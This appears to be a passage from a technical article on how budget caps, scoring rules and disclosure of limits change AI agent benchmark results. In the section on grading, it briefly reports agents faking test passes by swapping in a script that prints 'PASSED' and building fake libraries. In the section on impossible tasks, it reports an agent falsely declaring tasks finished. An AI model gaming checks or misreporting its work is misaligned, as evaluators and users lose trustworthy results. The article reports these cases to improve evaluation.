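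If a benchmark's longest task takes a person ten times as long as its typical task, the budget cap should be at least five to ten times what the typical task uses. It may need to be higher, because AISI's figures come from the successful runs that used the least budget, and individual tasks vary a lot around the trend. AISI has tested the relationship between human time and budget use only on software and cybersecurity tasks.

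A cap that is too low cuts off the longest tasks first. One long task, The Last Ones, takes a human expert about 20 hours, and no model that AISI tested completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A benchmark capped at 10 million tokens could record a failure on such a task for every agent, however capable.

#### Time horizons

The same effect changes the time horizon, a popular measure of progress. AISI defines it as the length of task, in human working time, that a model has an 80% chance of completing. For the best models on AISI's short hacking challenges, the horizon is about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million.

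The budget grew 20-fold here and the horizon sevenfold. If too few tokens were the only obstacle, the horizon should have grown at least 20-fold, given the relationship between tokens and human time. Many of the remaining failures must therefore have other causes.

Progress also appears faster with a larger budget. Among models released over the previous year, the trend is about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports that the horizon doubles every 40 to 50 days with the larger budget and every 67 to 91 days with the smaller one.

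In February 2026, AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months, using only the smaller budget. That estimate covered models going back to late 2024, and later models have clearly exceeded that trend. Any claim about how fast agents are improving should therefore include the budget and the period it covers.

#### Why two AISI results seem to disagree

AISI's July article reports that performance on software tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Bench Pro rose by about 25% when the budget went from 1 million to 10 million tokens. On the same benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues found gains of only 1.3 and 0.3 points, respectively.

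The two results are compatible because they measure gains from different starting budgets. The small gains came after 7.3 million tokens on Terminal-Bench and after 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro, when agents had already made most of their improvement. For SWE-Bench Pro, the two budget ranges don't overlap.

The 25% is probably also a relative increase, not 25 percentage points. The article gives a gain of about 22% for math and academic tasks. In the paper, the average score on FrontierMath rose 11.7 points to 62.5%, a relative increase of 23%.

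### Stopping when the curve keeps rising

Some curves don't plateau within any budget an evaluator can afford. In AISI's tests with the security company Irregular, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of points. Agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. One run at the 50-million cap cost about $10 on average, but a full evaluation costs much more because it needs many tasks and several runs of each.

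Irregular proposes choosing the budget by cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This figure is high when the budget is so small that almost every attempt fails, and also when it is so large that most of the extra money goes to runs that will never succeed. AISI suggests looking for the budget between these extremes that gives the lowest cost per success.

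Here is the calculation for Thorough at 5 cents a step, assuming that failed runs continue to the cap and that each successful run takes as many steps as the smallest cap at which it succeeds.

| Cap (steps) | Tasks solved | Steps used on all 100 tasks | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1,000 | $10.00 |
| 20 | 25 | 1,950 | $3.90 |
| 40 | 50 | 3,450 | $3.45 |
| 80 | 65 | 5,450 | $4.19 |
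| 160 | 70 | 8,250 | $5.89 |

Cost per success is lowest at a cap of 40 steps, where Thorough solves 50 tasks. Thorough can solve at least 20 more with a larger budget, so this cap would badly understate its ability. Choosing the cap with the lowest cost per success is sensible for a buyer with many similar tasks, but that cap is too low for an evaluator who wants to know what an agent can do at all.

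AISI is working on a different rule, the "minimum informative budget", in which the evaluator checks whether the set of tasks a model can solve has stopped growing as the budget rises. If the set is still growing, the evaluator can still publish the curve, along with the cap, the value of g and the share of unfinished runs. Readers can then see that the last point is a lower bound.

Reporting results at several budgets is becoming more common. Induction Labs' FrontierML benchmark scores models at several levels of computing power and data. Claude Opus 5.5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro were among the models that scored higher with larger budgets, according to EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* (2026).

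### The low end of the curve

Small budgets matter as much as large ones. McFadyen and colleagues point out that the high end of a curve shows what a well-funded group could achieve, while the low end shows what people with little money could do, including those who want to misuse a model. A single score at a very high cap hides the low end. Two models might both solve a dangerous task with 100 million tokens, even though one usually needs only 5 million.

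AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a security test on a simulated network with stronger defences than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. Both models in the title solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The cost of success also matters, because a 100% success rate doesn't show how much an attacker would have to spend.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, so at least one of the 12 would have succeeded on a budget of about $50. That isn't the price of a real attack, because AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start.

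The low end of the range also changes as prices fall. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) estimates from five benchmarks of math, science and games that the cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If prices for hacking tasks fell as fast, a $10 run would cost less than a dollar a year later. An evaluator who wants to know what people could do with $10 next year should therefore measure performance at budgets up to about $130 today.

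Measuring the low end usually requires no new runs, because the evaluator can rescore recorded runs at smaller step caps if the agent didn't know the cap. The range can reasonably start at the budget where an agent first solves more than 5% of the tasks, which McFadyen and colleagues call the onset. For a comparison of two agents, the range should start at the lower of their two onsets.

For Quick and Thorough, this means adding points at both ends. Quick already solves 30 tasks at 10 steps, so the curve should start at 5 steps or fewer. Thorough is still improving at 160 steps, so the evaluator should run it again with a cap of 320. The evaluator doesn't need to run Quick at 320 to show that it has levelled off, but doing so would let readers compare both agents over the full range.

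## Setting the rules at the limit

Two evaluators can stop the same agents at the same step and still publish different rankings. One may use completion-only scoring, which counts only submitted work, while the other uses stopped-state scoring, which grades whatever exists when the run ends. They may also differ in whether they tell the agents about the step limit. Either choice can change a score as much as a larger budget would.

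### Grading submitted or unfinished work

Completion-only and stopped-state scoring treat a run differently only if the cap interrupts it, so the choice matters most for agents that submit late.

Suppose that the second set of results for Quick and Thorough used completion-only scoring. At 20 steps, Quick leads by 42 tasks to 25. Between steps 20 and 40, Thorough submits correct fixes for another 25 tasks and Quick for another six. Suppose 20 of Thorough's fixes and two of Quick's already exist at step 20, and Thorough spends the remaining steps running its own tests. Stopped-state scoring then gives Thorough 45 tasks and Quick 44 at 20 steps, so the change in scoring reverses the order even though both agents behaved exactly as before.

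#### What automatic submission adds

SWE-Bench Pro still has a capped tier with its original limits of 50 model calls and $2 per attempt. The agent isn't told about either limit. When it reaches one, the harness submits the current code changes.

NS, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Scrouting*, ran three models under these rules on the benchmark's 266 Python tasks. For each model except Kimi K2.5, they also counted how many successes came from automatic submission. Only five attempts reached the $2 limit, so nearly all the attempts that were cut off had reached the limit on calls.

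| | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 158 | 149 | 139 |
| Runs submitted automatically | 48 | 126 | 94 |
| Solved by automatic submission | 24 | – | 33 |
| Solved without it | 134 | at most 140 | 106 |

Kimi's ten-task lead over GPT-5.2 probably depends on the scoring rule. Without automatic submission, Kimi would fall behind if at least 44 (35%) of its 126 automatic submissions were correct. The rate was 35% for GPT-5.2 and 50% for Claude, so if Kimi's unfinished work was about as good as theirs, it would be level with GPT-5.2 at best.

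The newer version of the benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro V2, limits time instead of calls. Dan and colleagues gave each task 50 minutes and graded the patch (set of code changes) that existed at the deadline. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the deadline in 78 of its 642 runs, and 65 of those runs still passed. If those 65 runs had counted as failures, its published score of 94.9% would have been about 84.7%, below the published score of every other system in the comparison. Some of the others would presumably have lost points too, but Dan and colleagues give this count only for Gemini.

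#### Which rule fits which use

Completion-only scoring fits work that nobody checks until the agent declares it finished. For example, a company might have an agent fix bugs overnight, with a separate system that automatically tests and merges whatever the agent submits. A correct fix that the agent never submits is worth nothing to that company.

Stopped-state scoring suits tasks with a deadline after which someone else takes over. An engineer who gives an agent 50 minutes during an outage will look at the code when the time is up, whether or not the agent has finished. The rule also suits researchers who want to know how soon an agent reaches a correct result, however long it then spends checking.

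Stopped-state scores can overstate how useful unfinished work is, because an engineer doesn't have the benchmark's hidden tests to identify the correct patches. An agent's decision to submit a patch is also some evidence that the patch is right. In the tests by NS and colleagues, about 62% of GPT-5.2's other runs solved the task, compared with 35% of those submitted automatically. For Claude, the figures were 61% and 50%. Part of this difference is probably because harder tasks take longer and hit the cap more often. Even so, a reviewer should expect more bad patches among the unfinished ones.

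If the agent isn't told about the step cap, an evaluator can get both scores from the same runs by grading every run's final state and recording whether the run ended in a submission.

### Defining what the grader sees

"Whatever exists at the cap" needs an exact definition, even for code. *Done, But Still Working* scored the changes recorded in the agent's working folder, which can differ from the patch file that the agent submits. The record omitted staged changes, which are edits already marked for the next commit in the version-control system Git. The paper's own scoring agreed with the official SWE-bench scoring, but this didn't reveal the omission because both used the same incomplete record.

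Where the grading takes place also matters. The original SWE-Bench Pro harness ran its tests in the container the agent had just used. Dan and colleagues showed that an agent could replace the Python program with a script that prints "PASSED" and pass without editing any source code. They also found real runs in which agents couldn't download a library and built a fake one outside the patch. Those runs passed in the agent's container but failed when the researchers applied the patch to a fresh copy. Stopped-state scoring should grade the work product in a clean environment, not everything the agent left behind.

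Some tasks produce nothing to grade until the very end, so stopped-state scoring can't give credit to an agent that runs out of steps before then. In one of the web tasks in *Odysseys*, Claude Opus 4.6 was asked to plan a birthday weekend in New York and write a trip summary. It spent 140 steps comparing hotel rates for every weekend in May, looked up Yankees home games, and used all 200 steps without writing the summary.

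One solution for such tasks is to disable the tools at the cap and ask for a final answer. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used this rule in one of its tests of search agents. The rule suits questions with short answers, but it gives an agent capped at ten calls an eleventh, so the extra call should count towards the budget or be reported separately.

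#### Impossible tasks

Some benchmarks include impossible tasks, such as changing a setting the program doesn't have. The correct response is to refuse. *CURA* (2026), a study of computer-use agents, has 27 such tasks, and its agent begins with a check that tries to identify them. The check has its own limit of 20 turns. It reached that limit on 14 tasks, and the system then treated those tasks as possible by default.

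If the grader checks only that the computer is unchanged, an agent can pass an impossible task by clicking around harmlessly until the cap, without recognizing that the task is impossible. A higher cap could then lower the agent's score by giving it time to change something. Requiring the agent to refuse explicitly prevents this under either scoring rule.

The rule at the limit can affect one agent more than another. In the same study, a small agent with 7 billion parameters reached the 100-step cap in 147 runs, 15 of which the grader still marked as correct. The stronger system failed 71 tasks. It wrongly declared that it had finished in 64 of them and ran out of steps without claiming success in only six, so changing the rule would make little difference to its score.

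#### Dropping or repeating unfinished runs

A few evaluations avoid grading unfinished work by rerunning the task. *EverydayBench* (2026), which tests 23 agent configurations on 77 everyday digital tasks, allows 3,000 seconds per conversation turn. If an attempt times out or crashes, the researchers exclude it and retry until one finishes without interruption.

This rule almost entirely removes the time limit's effect on the score. Suppose an agent finishes half its attempts in time and gets 80% of the finished ones right. It succeeds on 40% of first attempts, but with unlimited retries after timeouts it scores 80%. That score is a fair measure of quality when the agent finishes, similar to comparing models only on questions that all of them completed, which changed the leader on MATH-500. But it isn't a point on a budget curve, because the user also pays and waits for the attempts that timed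 out.

Dan and colleagues used a milder version when they compared three harnesses. If a run had not passed and had either reached the time limit or been killed by the infrastructure, they reran it once with fewer jobs on the server and counted the second result. This is reasonable because a busy server can make any agent miss a deadline. But the rule also gives a second chance to agents that are slow for reasons unrelated to the server, and not to faster agents that get the answer wrong.

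### Telling the agent about the cap

It seems natural to tell an agent how much budget it has, since people work differently when they have a deadline. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) gives a practical reason. Its version of mini-SWE-agent has a limit of 120 commands and, after each command, displays how many have been used. Without that number, agents tended to use the whole budget exploring and submit nothing.

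Two experiments have tested the effect of disclosure more directly, and they reached very different results.

#### An announcement that did not help

In *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?*, Nabi, Alam and colleagues (2026) gave an agent short Python programs, each with a bug. On every turn, the model rewrote the complete program. The harness then ran the hidden tests and reported to the model only how many passed.

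The main experiment used Qwen3-Coder 30B, an open model, on 136 programs from the HumanEvalFix benchmark. The cap was 1,532 tokens, enough for about two attempts. Each of the five conditions in the table had 544 runs. Runs without an enforced cap still had a hidden safety limit of 40,000 tokens.

| What the agent was told | Cap enforced | Runs that solved the task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 73.5% |
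| The cap | No | 76.5% |
| Nothing | Yes | 53.5% |
| A neutral sentence | Yes | 60.7% |
| The cap | Yes | 57.9% |

The neutral sentence was a placebo, about as long as the budget announcement, which said only that the task was part of a batch of automated evaluations. Adding any sentence to a prompt can change what a model does, and the placebo separated that effect from the effect of the budget information.

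Silently enforcing the cap lowered the agent's score by 20 points and cut the number of tokens per solved task from 13,720 to 1,179. The size of the drop depends on where the cap is set. On a smaller set of programs, the agent solved 63.0% with enough tokens for one attempt, 70.8% with enough for two and 82.4% with enough for four.

Compared with saying nothing, announcing the cap raised the success rate by 4.4 points, a statistically significant difference, but the neutral placebo sentence raised it by 7.2 points. Without the placebo, researchers would probably have concluded that disclosure works. Compared with the placebo, the announcement lowered the success rate by 2.8 points (95% confidence interval −6.2 to +0.7). With a tighter cap of 1,000 tokens, the announcement lowered it by 4.2 points (−8.1 to −0.2).

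Nabi and colleagues also tried a countdown that showed how many tokens remained on every turn. The agent solved the task in 58.0% of those runs and in 58.7% of the runs that showed an unrelated line instead. Each group had only 138 runs, so a difference of a few points could easily have gone unnoticed.

The result is strong evidence that the announcement didn't help much in this setting, but weaker evidence about why the placebo helped. The experiment used only one neutral sentence, and its mention of an evaluation may have changed how the model behaved.

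#### A running count that helped a great deal

Liu and colleagues tested Budget Tracker, which first gives the agent advice on how to use tools when a lot or a little of the budget remains. After every tool call, it shows the agent how many calls it has used and how many are left, with an instruction to make the best use of the rest.

Most of the paper is about search agents, but one experiment runs Gemini 3 Flash Preview in mini-SWE-agent on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

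| Cap (tool calls) | Solved without the tracker | Solved with it | Average calls without | Average calls with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 36.8% | 55.4% | 46.0 | 45.7 |
| 60 | 53.2% | – | 50.7 | – |
| 70 | 63.0% | 70.0% | 53.6 | 55.1 |

The gain at 50 calls was 18.6 points, far too large to be due to chance with 500 tasks. The agent made nearly the same number of calls with and without the tracker. It solved slightly more tasks with 50 calls and the tracker than with 60 calls and no tracker. A leaderboard that mixed disclosed and undisclosed caps could easily rank two agents in the wrong order.

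Without the tracker, raising the cap from 50 to 60 calls increased the average number of calls used per run by 4.7. By the same calculation as for WebShop, the 50-call cap stopped at least 47% of the runs. The 60-call cap stopped at least 29%.

Liu and colleagues don't say how they graded unsubmitted work in this experiment. If it counted as a failure, the tracker may have helped mainly by getting the agent to submit in time. The rise from 36.8% to 53.2% with ten more calls suggests that many silent runs were close to finishing. The smaller gain at 70 calls also fits this explanation, because fewer runs needed the warning.

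In the search experiments, the agents had a budget of 100 calls per tool and usually used far fewer. The tracker raised their accuracy by 1.0 to 2.6 points across three models and three benchmarks. In customer-service conversations, it raised the success rate by 7.7 points with a cap of 10 calls and by 4.2 points with a cap of 50. The largest gains came where the cap was tight, though the pattern isn't perfect.

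#### Why the results differ

| | Nabi and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-Coder 30B | Gemini 3 Flash Preview |
| Task | Repair one short program | Fix a bug in a full repository |
| Budget | Tokens for about two attempts | 50 or 70 tool calls |
| Message | The cap once, or a countdown | Advice, then a count after every call |
| Compared with | A neutral sentence or line | No message |
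| Agent must submit | No | Yes |

The need to submit is probably the most important difference. In the experiment by Nabi and colleagues, the harness tested every program as soon as the model wrote it, so an agent couldn't lose a correct answer by forgetting to submit it. With only two attempts, it also had almost nothing to plan. In mini-SWE-agent, an agent has to divide its calls between reading, editing and testing, and stop in time to submit.

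The unit of the limit may matter too, because an agent can count its remaining calls exactly but can't easily tell how many tokens its next reply will need. Nabi and colleagues raise this point and suggest repeating their experiment with a limit on rounds.

The size of the tracker's effect is uncertain because the study had no placebo. In the other study, adding an irrelevant sentence raised performance by 7.2 points. That number can't simply be subtracted from the tracker's 18.6-point gain, because the models and tasks were different, but some of the gain could come from the added text. Some could also come from the advice, which a bare count would not include.

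A better experiment would use full repositories, cap the number of calls, and compare four versions of the prompt: no message, neutral text of the same length after every call, the count alone, and the count with advice. Researchers would score every run under both rules. If the neutral text helped as much as the count, the budget information would be irrelevant. If the count helped only under completion-only scoring, the benefit would come from the agent submitting earlier. If it also helped under stopped-state scoring, that would show that the agent had found correct fixes sooner.

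Until someone runs that experiment, the evidence favors disclosing a cap on calls when agents have to submit and often run out of calls. It gives no reason to expect that announcing a token cap would help much in a short repair task. An evaluator who discloses the cap needs fresh runs at each budget, since the message changes what the agent does.

### Can agents predict that they will run out?

Knowing the cap helps an agent plan only if it can also estimate how much more work the task needs. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with five models in four settings: a box-pushing puzzle, questions that require searching, SWE-bench, and a simulated warehouse.

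They first recorded complete runs without announcing any budget. They then replayed each run up to each of its turns, told the same model how much it had used so far, and asked how much more it would need. The model could answer with a range or say that the task was impossible within the limit. Because they asked afterwards, the estimates did not add to the original run's usage.

In all 20 combinations of model and setting, the models underestimated how much more budget they would need more often than they overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. That rate fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

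Models that solved more tasks weren't reliably better at predicting their remaining cost. On SWE-bench, Claude Opus 4.7 solved 71.9% of its tasks, and its predicted ranges contained the true remaining cost 30.3% of the time. GPT-5.2 Instant solved 57.8%, but its ranges contained the true cost 44.3% of the time. Telling agents the cap may therefore help a weaker agent more than a stronger one, which could also change their ranking.

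This optimism helps explain why announcing a token cap might have little effect. An agent that predicts it will finish soon has no reason to save tokens. A countdown shows how much of the budget is left, but the agent still has to estimate how much it needs, and the models in this study estimated this poorly even when they had a count of the tokens already used.

The estimates were still useful for stopping runs that were going to fail. Lin and colleagues calculated what would happen if each run ended the first time its model declared the task impossible. This would have saved 28% to 64% of the tokens used in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 points. An agent with this rule would look slightly worse on a curve that plots success against the cap, but possibly better on one that plots success against average token use.

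### What an evaluator should state

A reader can interpret a capped score only if the evaluator publishes the following rules with it:

- **What ends a run.** The rule should cover the action in progress when the budget runs out. Nabi and colleagues blocked any call that might exceed the cap, and if a reply did exceed it, they ended the run without testing that reply.
- **What the grader checks.** This could be the agent's submission, the current files or a final answer requested at the cap. For code, the rule should cover new files and staged changes, and say whether grading takes place in a fresh container.
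- **What counts as success on an impossible task.** Running out of budget should not count as a refusal.
- **Which runs the evaluator repeats or excludes.** The cost of the discarded attempts belongs in the results.
- **What the agent is told.** The exact wording matters, along with how often the message appears and whether it includes advice. "Silent" should mean that no prompt or tool output mentions the limit.
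- **How many runs the cap ended, and how many of those passed.** With these two numbers for each agent, a reader can convert a stopped-state score into a completion-only one.

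## Measuring the curves and testing whether they cross

Once the unit, range and rules are settled, an evaluator can run the agents and draw their curves. Two curves can cross by chance, so the evaluator also has to test whether the agents' ranking really changes.

### Two ways to read a curve

A reader can start from either axis of the curve. A fixed-budget reading gives the number of tasks the agent solves within a chosen budget, and a fixed-target reading gives the budget the agent needs to reach a chosen score.

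Both readings are older than language models. An anytime algorithm is a program that returns a usable answer whenever someone interrupts it. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys ways to control systems built from such programs, for problems where computing the best answer would take too long or cost too much. Researchers describe an anytime algorithm by its performance profile, which plots the quality of its answer against time, and a budget curve is such a profile for an agent.

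The names of the two readings come from COCO, a platform for comparing programs that search for the minimum of a mathematical function. Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016), in *COCO*, draw a fixed budget as a vertical line through the chart and a fixed target as a horizontal one. They prefer the horizontal line because it supports statements such as "A is twice as fast as B". In their field, a vertical line gives a function value, and nobody can say in general how much harder it is to reach a value half as large. In a companion paper, Hansen, Tušar and colleagues (2016) call the platform's procedure "budget-free" because its central measure is the number of function evaluations needed to reach a given quality.

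Their objection to fixed budgets is weaker for agents. The share of tasks solved has a plain meaning, and most users have a budget in mind rather than a score. The fixed-target reading is still useful for showing what a better score costs. Here it is for the second set of invented results, with interpolation on a logarithmic scale:

| Tasks solved | Steps Quick needs | Steps Thorough needs |
|---|---|---|
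| 30 | 10 | 23 |
| 45 | 28 | 35 |
| 50 | 80 | 40 |
| 60 | More than 160 | 63 |

Thorough needs more than twice as many steps as Quick to solve 30 tasks, but half as many to solve 50. Quick does not solve 60 tasks within the budgets tested. Hansen, Auger and colleagues point out that this still gives a lower bound, so the evaluator should print "more than 160" instead of leaving the cell empty.

### Cutting recorded runs or starting afresh

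An evaluator can run each agent separately at every cap, or run it once at the highest cap and cut the recording at the lower ones. Separate runs at 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 steps take up to 310 steps per task. One recorded run takes at most 160 and also gives results at the caps between those five.

*Evaluating Las Vegas Algorithms* (Hoos and Stützle, 2013; first presented in 1998) recommends the second method for search programs that make random choices. The evaluator runs the program many times on a problem with a very high step limit, records the step at which each run succeeds, and plots the share of runs that had succeeded by each step. In one of the paper's charts, two programs' curves cross at about 120 steps. One program is ahead before that but levels off at about 9%, while the other keeps rising, so the step limit determines which program ranks higher.

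Restarting every 57 steps made the program that levelled off about 24% faster than its rival. Restarts may help coding agents less. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang and colleagues found that when an agent's first run on a task had failed, a second run succeeded only 16% of the time.

Recent evaluations of language models also cut recorded runs short to measure performance at smaller budgets. *AtlasNav* (2026), a study of agents that search document collections, records one run per question and scores it at several turn and cost checkpoints. Each checkpoint counts only the evidence and answers produced by then, and failed runs count as wrong answers. *Budget-Aware Anytime Reasoning with LLM-Synthesized Preference Data* (2026) applies the same idea to single answers to math and science questions. It freezes a model's reasoning every 100 tokens between 200 and 1,600 and scores the output at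 each point.

#### When cutting gives the right answer

Yang and colleagues proved when a recording can stand in for a live run. Their result covers any rule that only ends a run or chooses which version of the work to submit, and that decides using only what has happened so far. A silent step cap is the simplest example. Two conditions have to hold:

- The record preserves every observation, file state and token count that the rule or the grader needs.
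- The rule changes nothing for the agent or its environment before it ends the run.

The agent then receives the same inputs up to the stopping point whether or not the rule applies, so its actions, submitted work and cost follow the same probability distributions. The estimate from a recording is therefore unbiased, though it still varies with the sample of tasks and runs.

To use this result, Yang and colleagues collected about 6,000 runs of eight open models on tasks from SWE-bench Verified. One model, Qwen3.6-27B, ran in two harnesses, mini-SWE-agent and SWE-agent. For most runs, the researchers replayed the recorded commands in order on the original code, without calling the model. They saved the patch after every command, calculated the run's cost up to that point, and ran the hidden tests on each distinct patch.

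The reconstructed final patch matched the recorded one in 4,009 of the 4,012 runs they checked, and they excluded the other three. This is good evidence that the replay worked, but it covers only the end of each run. A command that behaved differently in the replay could make an intermediate patch wrong but leave the final one right. Evaluators planning new runs can avoid most of this risk by saving a copy of the work at every step, as Yang and colleagues did in their later runs.

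#### What the recordings showed

The recordings show how much work Qwen3.6-27B does after its own tests first pass:

| | mini-SWE-agent | SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the agent's tests passed | 60% | 90% |
| Further commands after the first pass | 18 | 44–51 |
| Share of those runs' cost after the first pass | 42% | 66% |
| Runs that ended with the same patch | 80–87% | 55–58% |

Most of the extra commands in mini-SWE-agent were further tests, new test scripts and cleanup. The later work in SWE-agent was more useful, repairing 24 failing patches and breaking three working ones. The agent was also bad at deciding when to stop. When Yang and colleagues asked it at the first pass whether it would submit, it answered yes in only 6% to 7% of 439 cases. In most of the cases where it continued, the patch already passed the hidden tests.

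This pattern doesn't hold for every model. Qwen3-Coder, the Gemma 4 models and GLM-4.7-Flash had a recognizable test pass in at most 6% of their runs, partly because some of these models check their work with their own scripts.

The same recordings can show the effect of a cap under different scoring rules. Yang and colleagues tested a cap at the 75th percentile of Qwen3.6-27B's normal run length, which would interrupt the longest quarter of runs. The cap saved 13% to 21% of the cost. The agent lost 8 to 16 points if interrupted runs counted as failures, but at most 4.3 points if the harness submitted the current patch instead. These figures come from an earlier version of the scoring that missed some edits, but the missed edits can't explain such a large gap between the two rules.

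#### Where cutting fails

Telling the agent its cap breaks the second condition, because the agent can act on that information long before the cap ends the run. For example, Budget Tracker's running count produced an 18.6-point gain at 50 calls, which recordings made without the count could not have shown.

A warning that arrives partway through a run affects only the later part of the curve. The harness in *AtlasNav* prompts an agent to stop broadening its search once the run reaches a set cost ($0.65 for GPT-5.6-Luna). A checkpoint at $0.40 is unaffected because the agent hasn't seen the warning. A checkpoint at $0.80 measures an agent that received the warning at $0.65, and moving the warning would require new runs.

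Changing the prompt also requires new runs, because recordings of the original agent can't show how a different prompt would affect its curve. Yang and colleagues added retrieved evidence to the task description. With the evidence, the agent had solved 51% of tasks by step 20, compared with 41% without it. By the end of the runs, the two versions were nearly level, at 64.6% and 65.2%. The evidence shifted the curve to the left without raising its plateau.

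The effect of even a small prompt change is hard to guess. An instruction to keep the agent's written thoughts short cut costs by 13% to 23% in a pilot, but by 3.9% in a larger planned test on 115 tasks.

Retraining can change the curve most of all. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) trained small reasoning models on math problems with a cap on answer length. An answer that reached the cap without a result earned no reward. The table shows one of these models, Qwen3.5-4B, before and after training with an 8k-token cap. It was tested on 60 competition problems, with 16 attempts at each.

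| Cap (tokens) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 4k | 0.3% | 22.7% |
| 8k | 9.2% | 50.4% |
| 16k | 34.2% | 56.5% |
| 32k | 65.4% | 56.5% |
| 64k | 78.8% | 56.5% |

The trained model leads the original by 41 points at the cap used in training but trails it by 22 points at 64k tokens. By interpolation, the curves cross at about 26k tokens. Models trained this way wrote about 6,200 tokens on average even when allowed 64k, while the original wrote about 27,300.

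These models wrote single answers and used no tools, so the numbers don't carry over to agents. The reversal is well supported, since it appeared in all 18 training runs on math problems, across three model families. The loss at large budgets was smaller on science and coding questions, and one model gained slightly on science. Making a trained model continue past its first answer did not restore the lost accuracy on the math problems. A team that retrains an agent for a tight budget therefore needs new runs at large budgets too, or it may miss that the new version is worse there.

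#### A step limit that changed a call budget

Other limits that applied while the runs were being recorded can also distort the result. Shao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Stored Evidence Stops Being Usable*, tested agents that answer questions by searching a store of past conversations. They let each run finish and then applied a budget of memory calls. A run that used three calls counted as a failure under a budget of two, even if its answer was correct.

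The table compares two memory systems, both used by the model Qwen3-8B, on the same 2,000 questions. Each question's store contained the relevant conversations and 400 irrelevant ones.

| Memory calls allowed | HippoRAG | LiCoMemory |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 58.2% | 52.2% |
| 3 | 58.2% | 53.6% |
| 5 | 58.2% | 63.1% |

HippoRAG looks everything up in a single call, so a larger budget can't improve its results. LiCoMemory lets the agent search repeatedly, and in one fixed set of recordings it clearly overtakes HippoRAG somewhere between three and five calls.

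Shao and colleagues then tested how much LiCoMemory's results depended on a separate limit on the number of steps an agent could take. In the original recordings, the step limit was low and no run of Qwen3-8B used more than two memory calls. The researchers reran the 4,485 of 10,000 runs that had used exactly two calls, this time with a limit of six steps. With these reruns included, 37.65% of the 10,000 runs went over the two-call budget. The share with a correct answer within two calls fell from 61.5% to 52.8%, while the share with a correct answer at any point rose by 1.7 percentage points.

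The low step limit had apparently made the agent answer after its second call, since it kept searching when it had more steps. The 61.5% measures how well it does when it has to answer after two calls, and the 52.8% measures how often it stops on its own by then with a correct answer. Qwen3-32B lost only 1.8 points on this measure and the largest Qwen model lost almost nothing, so the choice of method affects some agents far more than others.

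The step limit may even determine the ranking. The LiCoMemory figures in the table come from the runs with the higher limit. If the lower limit added the same 8.7 points on these questions, LiCoMemory would score about 61% with two calls and beat HippoRAG there as well. An evaluator who cuts recordings should therefore report every other limit on the runs. If the deployed harness will demand an answer at the cap, the evaluation should too.

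#### Choosing a method

If the agent isn't told about the cap and the cap only ends the run, cutting recorded runs at each cap is better than running the agent again. It takes fewer runs, and it removes the noise from differences between separate runs, because every point on the curve comes from the same ones. That noise probably caused much of the "overthinking" that Guedes de Souza and Panisson reported, since they made a fresh call at each cap.

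Fresh runs are necessary if the agent learns about the cap, if its prompt or training changes with the budget, or if the harness asks for a final answer. If it is unclear whether fresh runs are needed, an evaluator can rerun a sample of tasks at one low cap and compare the results with the recordings cut at that cap. A difference larger than the usual variation between runs means the cap is changing what the agent does.

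### Best result so far, current state or submission

A recording contains several versions of the agent's work, so the evaluator has to decide which one counts at each budget. Suppose Thorough has a correct fix at step 30, breaks it at step 50, repairs it at step 70 and submits it at step 90. The same run then gives three different curves:

| Cap (steps) | Best so far | Current state | Submitted |
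|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| 40 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 60 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 80 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 100 | Pass | Pass | Pass |

A best-so-far curve can never fall, since a task that has passed once stays passed. McFadyen and colleagues, who plotted curves of this kind, define the score of run i with a budget of t tokens as

S_i(t) = s_i if t ≥ κ_i, and 0 otherwise

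Here s_i is the best score of any submission in run i, and κ_i is the number of tokens the agent had used when it first earned that score. The curve is the average of S_i(t) over all runs.

In the earlier notation, the best-so-far curve is G(b), and the current-state curve, which can fall, is G(b) − L(b). Plotting both shows how much correct work the agents spoil. If PC Agent-E's drop at 50 steps came from spoiled work, a best-so-far curve alone would have hidden it.

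The difference can be large when agents submit more than once. In the runs without feedback, McFadyen and colleagues also tried counting only the first or the last submission, which lowered the solve rate on most of their benchmarks. It fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. The solve rate did not change on SWE-Bench Pro, because models that found a correct answer kept it.

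Using a best-so-far score to predict real performance assumes that a user could pick out the correct version. Yang and colleagues tested a simple rule in which the harness submitted the earlier patch if the agent changed it after its tests had passed and never saw them pass again. This added at most 0.4 points for Qwen3.6-27B in mini-SWE-agent. McFadyen and colleagues had more success in a small pilot, where a language model chose among the submissions and recovered much of the gap on some benchmarks.

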